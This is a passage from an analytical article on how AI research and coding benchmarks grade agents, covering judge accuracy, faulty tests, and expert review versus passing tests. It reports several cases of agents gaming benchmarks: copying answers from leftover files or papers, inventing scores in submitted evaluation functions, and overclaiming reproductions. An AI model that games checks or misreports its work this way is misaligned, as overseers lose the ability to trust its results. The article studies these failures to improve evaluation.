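Knowing the Code-Dev score therefore reduces the typical error in predicting the full score by only about 12%. Starace and colleagues don't specify whether each data point was a paper or a single run. If the points were the 20 papers, the full scores had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and predicting them from the line would reduce the typical error to just under 10 points. For a paper with a Code-Dev score of 60%, the line predicts a full score of 32%, but the actual score could easily be anywhere from 13% to 51%. With so few papers, the correlation is also uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval would run from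 about 0.05 to 0.76.

Some of this scatter comes from chance differences between runs. On a paper about statistical inference from simulations, three runs of the o1 agent scored 22.0%, 4.3% and 18.2%. Such noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying values are closely related. Averages over many runs per paper would probably correlate more strongly, but the extra runs would use up much of the money Code-Dev saves.

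Applying the line to later models would be a mistake, because it gives an agent with a perfect Code-Dev score only 50% on the full benchmark. An agent whose code is truly correct should come close to 100%, since that code will run and reproduce the results. The low slope partly reflects how rarely o1's code worked. A newer model that tests and repairs its programs should do better than the line predicts, while one that is good at writing plausible code could do worse. The human researchers scored 41.4%, above the 37.6% that the line predicts when their code score of 72.4% is used in place of a Code-Dev score.

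### How accurately the judge graded each type

To check the judge, Starace and colleagues built a second benchmark, JudgeEval. They took partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the papers' original code, and had people grade every criterion. They compared several language models' grades with the human ones.

They summarise accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

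F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Suppose a judge passes 100 criteria, 72 of them correctly, and wrongly fails another 28. Its precision and recall are both 0.72, and so is its F1. A perfect judge scores 1. These were the results for o3-mini and for random verdicts:

| Judge | Code development | Execution | Result match | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Random verdicts | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

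As a judge, o3-mini came close to the human graders on result criteria but was only about halfway from random to perfect on code criteria. The other four judge models were also most accurate on result criteria, and three of them were more accurate on execution than on code.

The most likely explanation is that the output of a run makes a written criterion easier to judge. To grade a result criterion, the judge can look for two accuracy figures in a table and see which is higher. To grade a code criterion, it has to work out what a program would do and compare that with the paper's method. If the repository is too long to read in full, the judge first picks the ten most relevant files from a list of file names, so it may never see the function it needs.

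The comparison is not a controlled experiment. Result criteria may be easier to grade, and they are much less common than the other types, so the 0.94 is probably based on fewer cases. Some submissions may also have produced no output, which would make them easy to fail. A better test would have the judge grade the same criteria with and without the output of a run. Even so, the pattern is a problem for Code-Dev, because it keeps only the criteria that the judge graded least accurately.

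F1 also doesn't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient. Correcting a raw score for errors requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and PaperBench doesn't report both for each type of criterion. These judges are old now, and researchers have since evaluated newer ones on other kinds of written work.

### Scores since 2025

Code-Dev scores have risen sharply. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 64.8% for its own previous model, Qwen3.7-Max. The results table calls the benchmark "PaperBench", and only a note below it says that the scores are for Code-Dev. The 93.0% is therefore not comparable with the 21.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got on the full benchmark. The closest earlier figure is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, although that came from a different agent program and judge.

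Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and did not report the judge's accuracy on these rubrics. Leniency alone is unlikely to explain the 93% score. Even if the judge passed all of the correct work and half of the incorrect work, 86% of the work would have to be correct to reach that score. Contamination is a more serious concern, because almost all of the authors' code has been online since about 2024. Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have learned it in training. In any case, as Lin and colleagues point out, a score near the maximum on Code-Dev does not show whether the code runs or reproduces the papers' results.

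Scores that include execution have also risen, though the published figures are harder to compare. OpenAI runs the full procedure on only the ten papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of external data, and gives the agent one attempt without web access. On this subset, GPT-5 scored 24% in 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 40% that November, and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 39% in December. GPT-5.2-Codex then scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model, according to its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release.

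The 93% and 40% scores are for different models, released months apart, and come from different sets of papers, judges and criteria, so the difference between them doesn't show that half of the code fails when run. Measuring how running the code changes the score would require rerunning the repositories that Qwen3.8-Max wrote and grading them on the full rubrics.

By July 2026, OpenAI no longer used PaperBench to assess whether its models could speed up AI research. The company had revised its list of tests for GPT-5.6 to include more realistic tasks, after finding that scores on one older test were close to the maximum and that another contained problems nobody could solve under the test conditions. Four of the five tests on the new list rely on measured performance. In one, the agent has to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a target level of quality.

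## CORE-Bench and SocSci-Repro-Bench: answers obtained by running published code

In a reproduction task, unlike on PaperBench, the agent starts with the authors' code and data. It installs the software the code needs, works out which script produces the requested result, fixes whatever has stopped working since publication, runs the script and reports a value.

The grader often only compares the agent's answer with the benchmark builders' own, which doesn't establish that the agent ran anything. A correct answer is strong evidence of a successful run only if the agent had no easier way to get it. But the answer may be in a results file left in the folder, in the published paper, or in the language model's memory of that paper.

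CORE-Bench (Siegel et al.) tests agents at three difficulty levels on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The papers come from CodeOcean, a website where researchers deposit code and data in a form that others can run. At the easy level, the agent receives the output of a finished run and only has to find the answer in it. At the medium level, it gets instructions for rebuilding the software environment and running the code. At the hard level, it gets only the code, the data and the README file. The questions and grading are the same at all three levels, so a correct answer at the hard level is graded the same as one at the easy level, where the agent runs no code.

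To guard against guessing, Siegel and colleagues included at least one hard-to-guess question in every task, such as a network's test accuracy after its tenth pass through the training data. The agent must also answer all the questions in a task correctly. These precautions make lucky guesses rare but do not prevent copying.

### Correct answers that the grader rejected

The best agent in 2024 solved 21% of the hard tasks. In December 2025, the benchmark's team declared it solved in the post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in the team's own agent program, CORE-Agent. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it scored 78%. After checking the results by hand, the team accepted answers on eight tasks that the automatic grader had rejected and dropped one task because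 its dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95%, so most of the agent's apparent failures were due to faults in the benchmark.

Some of these false fails came from the prediction interval. Only 17 of CORE-Bench's 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the others, the builders' three runs agree exactly, so the interval shrinks to a single point and the grader rejects an answer that differs in the last decimal place. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a newer reproduction benchmark, avoids this with a minimum tolerance. It uses five reference runs and accepts any answer within 1% of their mean, even if the prediction interval is narrower. If all five runs give an accuracy of 91.0%, the grader accepts anything from 90.1% to 91.9%. This raises the risk of false passes, since an agent could mistakenly report another method's accuracy from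 the same results table and still fall within that range.

### Errors and shortcuts in the agents' logs

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 45 hard tasks used for testing. They had language models search the best agents' logs for suspicious steps, then read the flagged cases and all the failed runs themselves. They looked for runs marked as failed in which the agent had solved the task, runs marked as passed in which it had skipped the reproduction or computed the wrong thing, and answers that an agent could read from a file already in the folder.

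Of the 45 tasks, 31 contained an error, allowed a shortcut, or both. Fifteen contained errors. In seven of these, the grading could reject a correct answer. Four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had the wrong ground truth (the question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the stored answer was the lowest). Twenty tasks, including four of the 15 with errors, allowed a shortcut.

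One question asked how many methodological arguments researchers had offered in defence of a study that failed to replicate. An agent could answer it by counting the rows marked "TRUE" in a data file, without running the analysis. Another asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order.

It takes judgement to separate a shortcut from an efficient solution. Nadgir and colleagues had no objection when an agent ran only the part of the code it needed, or wrote a small script of its own, as long as it really computed the answer. Their main decisions were as follows:

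| Automatic grade | What the log revealed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The agent computed the answer, though it ran only part of the code | None |
| Correct | The agent guessed the answer or took it from an existing file | Remove the task or question |
| Incorrect | The agent's work was right, and the question, ground truth or grading was wrong | Correct the task or its grading |
| Incorrect | The task needed data or software that no longer existed | Remove the task |
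| Incorrect | The agent made a mistake | None |

Nadgir and colleagues argue that these problems were hard to find before agents became good at the tasks. The agents of 2024 often got stuck installing software, so they rarely gave a correct answer that the grader would reject. There were also too many genuine failures for a few unfair ones to stand out. Once an agent fails only a handful of tasks, someone can read every log, and a task that several strong agents fail for no visible reason is an obvious one to check for errors.

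One such task exposed a weakness in the validation. The builders' three runs had all given the same answer, but when several agents failed without making any apparent mistake, the researchers ran the script twice more and found that its output varied. Three matching runs are weak evidence that a result is stable. If a script gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the chance that three runs agree is

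0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52.

Another task's answer depended on whether the agent used Python 3.6, as the original authors had, or Python 3.12 with newer libraries. Repeating a run on one machine would never reveal the difference.

The argument about weak agents is less convincing for the shortcuts. An agent doesn't need to get the code working to read an old results file, and the builders could have searched each folder for the answers before testing any agents. SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of social science papers, removed such files from the start.

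### CORE-Bench v1.1 and papers from other fields

To build version 1.1, Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of the 45 tasks and edited 15. They added 10 tasks made in the same way, for a total of 39. The new grading program accepts small numerical differences, unrounded values where the reference is rounded, and more than one answer where the code's output supports several.

The top scores are still close to the maximum. Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent scored 100%, which is good evidence that all the tasks are solvable, and the next four agents scored 97.4%, missing one task each. With only 39 tasks, these scores are statistically indistinguishable, and the 95% confidence interval for the perfect score runs from 91% to 100%. CORE-Agent did much worse with GPT-5.4, which scored 51.3% in it but 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex at the same reasoning setting.

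The clean-up therefore gave no evidence that the strongest agents had depended on shortcuts. But it can't be used to measure how much shortcuts had raised any agent's score, because Nadgir and colleagues made several changes at once. Removing shortcuts should lower scores, while grading more fairly and removing unsolvable tasks should raise them.

An agent could also have done well by fitting the benchmark's particular fields and formats, so the researchers prepared 19 out-of-distribution tasks from engineering, physics, economics and computer science. Twelve versions of Codex scored between 84.2% and 100% on them, and two solved every task. The ability seems to carry over to new fields, although with so few tasks, each one changes the score by more than five percentage points. The scores may also be slightly too high. In a last round of checks, the researchers removed five tasks and regraded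 one, but they examined only tasks that these same agents had failed, so any false passes remained.

Version 1.1 still grades only the reported values, and the agents had full access to the web. In one run, GPT-5.4 found its input folder empty because the links to the data were broken. It searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a value from the wrong experimental condition. The grader rejected that value but would probably have accepted the one for the right condition.

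An agent can pass without getting the published code to run. When the original code broke, agents usually made a targeted repair, but in 59 cases they abandoned it and wrote a replacement. About two-thirds of the replacements led to an accepted answer. Such an answer may be sound, and arguably stronger evidence for the finding than a rerun, but it is little evidence of whether the published code works.

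### SocSci-Repro-Bench

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, which makes copying harder. The benchmark has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, psychology, sociology and communication. The researchers excluded papers whose code couldn't produce at least two of the published figures or tables. They ran the remaining code three times and kept only results that matched the published finding in every run, rejecting, for example, a task that gave 3.73, 3.74 and 3.73. This rule is stricter than CORE-Bench's prediction interval, though an unstable result can still pass by luck.

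Ten of the 221 tasks are impossible because the necessary data are missing. For example, a paper on cheating in online surveys used German and American samples, but only the German one is public. For the question of what proportion of the American respondents cheated, the correct answer is "No Data".

Alizadeh and colleagues removed titles, authors' names and stored results from the folders, and blocked web searches. They then ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex three times each. Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex.

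Much of the gap came from runs that produced no answer. Codex produced none on 17.8% of tasks, often because a script needed missing software or pointed to a folder on the author's computer, while Claude Code always worked around such obstacles. The scores also depend on the setup as well as the model. GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench v1.1, where it could use the web and the papers came from a platform with standardised software environments. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, the two agents also had different instructions, because Codex scored only 47.2% with those written for Claude Code.

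The researchers tested whether the agents remembered the papers by asking them to identify each one from its anonymised files. Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for 11.1% of the papers, and Codex for none. This makes widespread recall unlikely, although a model could remember a result without being able to name its source.

Seeing paper titles and author names did seem to help agents on CORE-Bench. On its 28 social science papers, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% with this information visible. After the researchers removed it, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents had been retrieving some answers. That is plausible, but most of Codex's decline came from a rise in failed runs, from none to 16.7%. Codex may have previously filled in a remembered answer when the code broke, or the editing may have removed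 information that had helped it run the code. Checking the logs of the original runs could show which explanation is right.

### What happened when agents had the paper

In a further test, Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents the published paper along with the code and data. Someone reproducing a study would normally have the paper, and it can explain how the files fit together. But it also contains the answers. In a third version, the agents had the paper and a prompt that asked them to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

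| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4 | 100.0 | 62.1 | 100.0 |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 90.0 |
| Code, data, paper and the prompt to match it | 94.1 | 70.0 | 74.1 | 60.0 |

Given only the code and data, both agents recognised every impossible task. When Claude Code was also given the paper, its accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to report the printed result instead of saying that the data were missing. Its overall score still rose slightly, since the impossible tasks make up less than 5% of all tasks. On the other 211 tasks, the published averages imply that its accuracy rose from about 93% to 96%.

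That gain is hard to interpret because every answerable task has a ground truth that matches the paper, so an agent that copies the printed number gets full marks. Copying counts as an error only on the impossible tasks. The paper may have helped Claude Code run the analyses correctly, or the agent may have copied some answers on the answerable tasks too, and the scores don't show which. The same doubt applies to Codex, which left fewer tasks unanswered when it had the paper.

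The sample is only 30 attempts, three on each of ten tasks, so Claude Code's 63.3% means 19 correct answers and 11 errors. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 46% to 78%. But an agent that copies an answer once is likely to do so again on the same task. If all three runs of a task always agreed, there would in effect be only ten observations, and the interval would widen to about 34% to 85%. Claude Code's 11 errors must have involved at least four tasks, so one odd question can't explain them, but Codex's three errors could all have come from a single task. The test therefore gives good evidence that access to the paper can lead an agent to copy, but only a rough idea of how often.

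It is also unclear how much the prompt added. Alizadeh and colleagues say it reduced Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks from 100% to 70%, but the 100% comes from the runs without the paper. In the runs that included the paper, Claude Code made 21 correct attempts with the prompt and 19 without it, which is no clear difference. Codex fell from 27 correct attempts to 18 when the prompt was added, so the prompt probably did encourage it to copy.

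### Cheating on a measured score

Agents can also cheat when the task has no published answer to copy. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gave agents 48 machine-learning papers with their code and data, and asked them to beat each paper's reported score. A grading program runs an evaluation function that the agent writes and submits. The agent can make this function return an invented score, and running the function will not reveal that the score is invented.

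This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal scoring rule while defeating its purpose. To detect it, Moukpe and colleagues looked for numbers written directly into the code, checked that training had left the expected files and logs, and had a language model review the full record of each run. These checks flagged between 9.4% and 47.9% of runs with one agent program, depending on the model and the time limit, and no runs with another program that the researchers had designed themselves.

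The models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now well out of date. Moukpe and colleagues also did not measure how often their checks were wrong, and some rules, such as one that searches the code for words like "dummy", could easily flag honest work. The rates are therefore approximate, and the zero doesn't prove that the second program prevents gaming. Even so, the results are a reason to inspect how an agent produced its score before accepting an improvement.

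### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

Several newer benchmarks require a matching value and evidence that the agent obtained it by running code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The agents knew the target value, so a match alone would not have shown that they had reproduced the result. A language model auditor traced each reported number back through the logs and output files, and could recalculate it from the saved outputs. An agent scored zero if it had copied the number from the paper or written it into the code.

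The agents claimed 128 successful reproductions in 400 attempts, and the auditor confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 successes when the auditor confirmed 10, but another underclaimed, reporting 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. Outright copying was fairly rare, with nine runs failing mainly because the agent repeated a number supplied with the authors' files. More often, agents ran the wrong experiment or never checked their own code against the paper.

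An audit of this kind depends on records that researchers often don't keep. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found that 83% of the systems have public code, but only 38% have public random seeds and logs, which are needed to trace a result. Without those records, an agent that reproduced a result can leave the same files as one that only wrote plausible code.

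Auditing also brings back some of the uncertainty of an LLM judge. Salunkhe and colleagues had people grade 396 of the runs without seeing the auditor's scores, and their verdicts on whether a result had been reproduced agreed with the auditor's with an F1 of 0.82. A program that compares two numbers is more consistent, but it can't detect copying. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for studies of cancer records. A language model checks the agent's method and extracts its result, which must fall within 5% of the published figure.

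RECLAIM grades more strictly than CORE-Bench but did less to validate its tasks. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't reproduce the target results before testing the agents. In 76 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but got a value outside the tolerance, and they can't tell whether the agent, random variation or the paper was at fault. For ReproBridge, Wang and colleagues validated the tasks by having five people separately run each experiment to establish the reference values. They also had a language model audit the agents' runs. If the audit flags a measurement as possibly copied or substituted, a second reviewer tries to refute the finding before the result loses credit.

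## SWE-bench: passing tests compared with expert review

SWE-bench grades an agent by running the code it wrote, so the agent can't pass by reporting a number it found in an old results file. The tasks are software repairs and new features, not research, but they are useful here because project maintainers have reviewed changes that passed the tests, and engineers have audited the tests.

### From a merged change to a task

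In an open-source project, someone describes a bug or a missing feature in a report called an issue. A developer proposes a change to the code, called a pull request. The project's maintainers review the change and merge it into the project if they are satisfied. A good change usually includes new tests of the behaviour it adds or repairs.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe how the benchmark tests an agent. The agent gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the human-written fix was merged, but not the fix or its tests. The grader applies the agent's change and runs two sets of tests, both of which must pass. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, check whether the agent solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the fix, check whether the agent broke anything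 else.

Running the tests before and after the human fix proves that the task has a solution and that the tests can distinguish it from the unfixed code. It doesn't show that a different correct fix would pass or that an incomplete one would fail.

The original benchmark has two main successors. SWE-bench Verified, from 2024, has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. OpenAI selected the tasks by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates. The reviewers estimated that 39% of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Its tasks need larger changes than those in Verified, and each comes with written requirements as well as a description of the problem.

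### METR's reviews of agents' changes

In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large projects. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now long out of date, passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers then read one submission for each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge.

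Only four of those 15 submissions had passed the tests, too few to estimate reliably how often passing work is mergeable. None of the four was accepted, which gives a 95% confidence interval of zero to about 60% for the true rate. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems, but only one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, compared with the average of 1.3 hours per task that the original developers had spent across the 18 tasks. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and METR describes the time estimates as very rough.

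In METR's larger study, from March 2026, four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. They could accept it or request revisions, and METR told them to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

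The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes without being told that the projects had already merged them. They accepted only 68%. METR took this as the most that any agent could expect from these reviewers and divided each agent's acceptance rate by it:

corrected score = share of tasks with an accepted change / 0.68.

An agent whose changes the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks therefore gets a corrected score of 50%. On average, the corrected scores were 24.2 points below the test scores. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these two gaps imply the underlying averages, which are approximate because of rounding:

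| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| Corrected | 58% | 33% | 24 points |

METR's best-known conclusion is that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. This is a share of the passing changes, while the 24 points are a share of all tasks. In the table's averages, maintainers rejected about 60% of passing changes before the correction and 42% after it.

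The correction is uncertain because it is based on 47 human fixes. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected gap between 15 and 29 points. METR didn't include this uncertainty in its error bars. Even with a 15-point gap, the agents did much better on the tests than in the maintainers' reviews.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that were the best available at release.

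### Objections to using maintainers as the standard

The maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes, even though their projects had merged all of them, so their judgment may not be a reliable standard. Some of these rejections reflect disagreement over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR repeated the comparison, accepting any change rated more than 80% of the way there, and the agents' corrected scores were still roughly half their test scores. Disagreement among maintainers therefore doesn't explain most of the gap.

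A more serious objection is that the agents had only one attempt. A human contributor normally gets comments and revises the change, and the merged fixes that set the 68% baseline had generally been through that process. METR thus compared agents' first drafts with humans' final versions. A commenter on the forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* guessed that projects accept fewer than half of human submissions on the first pass. If that is right, a fairer baseline would be lower and the gap smaller. METR accepts the objection and doesn't claim that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standards.

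Maintainers also reject changes for reasons other than correctness. METR sorted the rejections into failures of core function, damage to other code, and poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Someone who only wants a bug fixed may not care about code quality. But the maintainers also found changes that passed every test without solving the problem, and those are false passes even for someone who only wants the fix.

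Expert review can also miss problems, particularly when nobody runs the code. For example, a reviewer may think a change looks efficient, but can't confirm that it makes the software faster without measuring the speed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' changes that were meant to speed up software. Of 30 that projects had merged, 18 delivered the improvement, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. For 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown an improvement.

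### Faults in the tests

OpenAI audited both successor benchmarks in 2026. The first audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty tasks are hard to pass and so were more likely to be in the sample. But the 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated a year earlier.

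OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. The best scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents investigated each task in its software environment and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any broken tasks it missed.

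OpenAI groups the faults into four types:

- **Overly strict tests** demand a detail of implementation that the agent had no reason to choose. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the issue asks a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out something that the tests check. A human developer had fixed three bugs in a function from SymPy, a mathematics library, but the task describes only one of them. Agents often fixed that bug correctly and failed the tests for the other two.
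- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description asks for one space where the hidden test expects two.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete solution can pass.

The first three faults cause false fails, and only low-coverage tests cause false passes. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The difference of about 39 tasks could account for much of the gap between 249 and 200. The agent-assisted review probably named low coverage less often because a false pass looks like any other success, whereas a false fail produces a failed run that an investigator can examine.

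A pass can also be misleading when the test is too strict. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the real project had added a parameter of that name. An agent that remembers the original fix can therefore score higher on such a task than a better programmer who doesn't remember it.

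### What happened after repairs

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. In most categories, the faults they list would have made correct work fail:

| Fault | Tasks repaired or discarded | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 141 | False fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | False fails |
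| Grading program or software environment is faulty | 247 | False fails |
| Tests check too little | 34 | False passes |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | Task easier than intended |
| Other | 21 | Mixed |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but they were not necessarily all broken. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to the grading files, often just to run fewer irrelevant tests. Excluding those leaves 257 tasks, or 35% of the benchmark, which is close to the engineers' count in OpenAI's audit.

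A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, checked each rewritten instruction by implementing it from the text alone. The team kept the rewrite only if this implementation passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check for false fails than rerunning the original fix, because it tests whether someone can succeed without knowing how the first developer did it.

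Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and at least one system solves each of them. The repairs seem to have helped. Of 27 tasks whose instructions were rewritten, every agent had failed 18 in their original form, and all the leading systems now solve 15. The original instructions were probably at fault in those cases, although some of the agents differed between the two rounds.

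Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models instead of engineers to look for overly strict tests. Both models read each task's instructions and tests, and a task was flagged only if both judged its tests too strict. They flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks with known answers, the models caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, though most of the tasks with known answers were clear cases.

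Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged Verified tests and reran 2,186 changes that had failed them, all from the top 30 entries on the leaderboard. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Some of these changes were still incorrect, because looser tests also accept more incorrect work. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed changes passed, and most of the ones they inspected had missed part of the problem. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these changes that the original tests wrongly rejected.

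This evidence casts doubt on an assumption in METR's March study, that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR had checked the assumption on 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change on only one task. But METR didn't choose the sample at random, and one in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. In Aggarwal and Hu's data, by contrast, roughly a third of the failed changes passed the looser tests. Their agents were generally stronger than METR's, so more of the failures could have been due to the tests. If maintainers would have merged some of the failed changes in METR's study, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

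Tests also commonly pass incorrect changes. Aggarwal and Hu cite earlier work in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the changes from the top 30 entries that had passed the original tests. Those entries solve about 75% of the tasks on average, so the rejected changes account for about 15 points of their average score. Counting every change that passed the looser tests would raise the median entry's score by 9 points. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so the total score can look about right even when many individual tasks are graded incorrectly.

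### Combining tests with maintainers' criteria

Some newer benchmarks try to capture what maintainers look for. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task writing criteria for their own projects. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides these criteria into blockers, which a change must meet to be merged, and lesser points of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Tests check behaviour where possible, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

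Before any agent is scored, the task's author also checks for false passes by trying to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution, and for false fails by writing a valid solution that differs from the original. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) includes similar test cases with nearly half of 100 expert-written tasks.

One FrontierCode task shows that a maintainer's standard can go well beyond behaviour. The agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so no test of the program's current output could have caught this. The change still failed a blocker, because a later edit to the function would affect only the first line.

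According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 45.5% on the October version. This is far below the 99.4% reached on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, but FrontierCode's tasks are also larger and its prompts less detailed, so maintainers' criteria explain only part of the gap. The new version also gives some reason to doubt merged code as a standard, because in 80% of its tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because the reviewers had found subtle problems in the original.

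### How much applies to research code

The weakness in validation also affects research benchmarks. EXP-Bench's instructions, for example, left out parameter values that the original script contained. The problem may be worse in research, because a research question often has more acceptable methods than a bug has acceptable fixes. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 team had a second person work from the instructions alone, and this check would suit research tasks too.

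Benchmark builders could also check for false passes by removing one piece of a reference solution and seeing whether it still earns full marks. *Veritas* (2026) reports that this happened on 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. For a research task, they could delete a control condition from the reference experiment, or train one of the models for half as long, and see whether it still passes.

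The 24-point gap is less likely to carry over. Part of it reflects the needs of large projects that many people will maintain for years, whereas a script for one experiment may never run again after the paper appears. The warning function would be good enough for such a script. Some research code does have to last. *MathlibPR* (2026) studies contributions to Mathlib, a shared library of computer-checked mathematics. The computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but the study's criteria for merging also cover naming, documentation, the choice of file and whether people can follow the proof.

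False passes may be a bigger problem in research than in software. A mature software project has tests that developers have added over many years, and each SWE-bench task comes from a change whose intended behaviour somebody already knew. Most research code has no such tests, and nobody knows the right answer to a new experiment in advance.

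## MechEvalAgent: reviewing research with and without running it

When a study has no tests and no known answer, a reviewer has to judge the work itself, often from the paper alone. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, measured how much difference it makes when the reviewer can run the code. They built an AI reviewer called MechEvalAgent and compared it with two versions that could only read, on the same 30 research projects.

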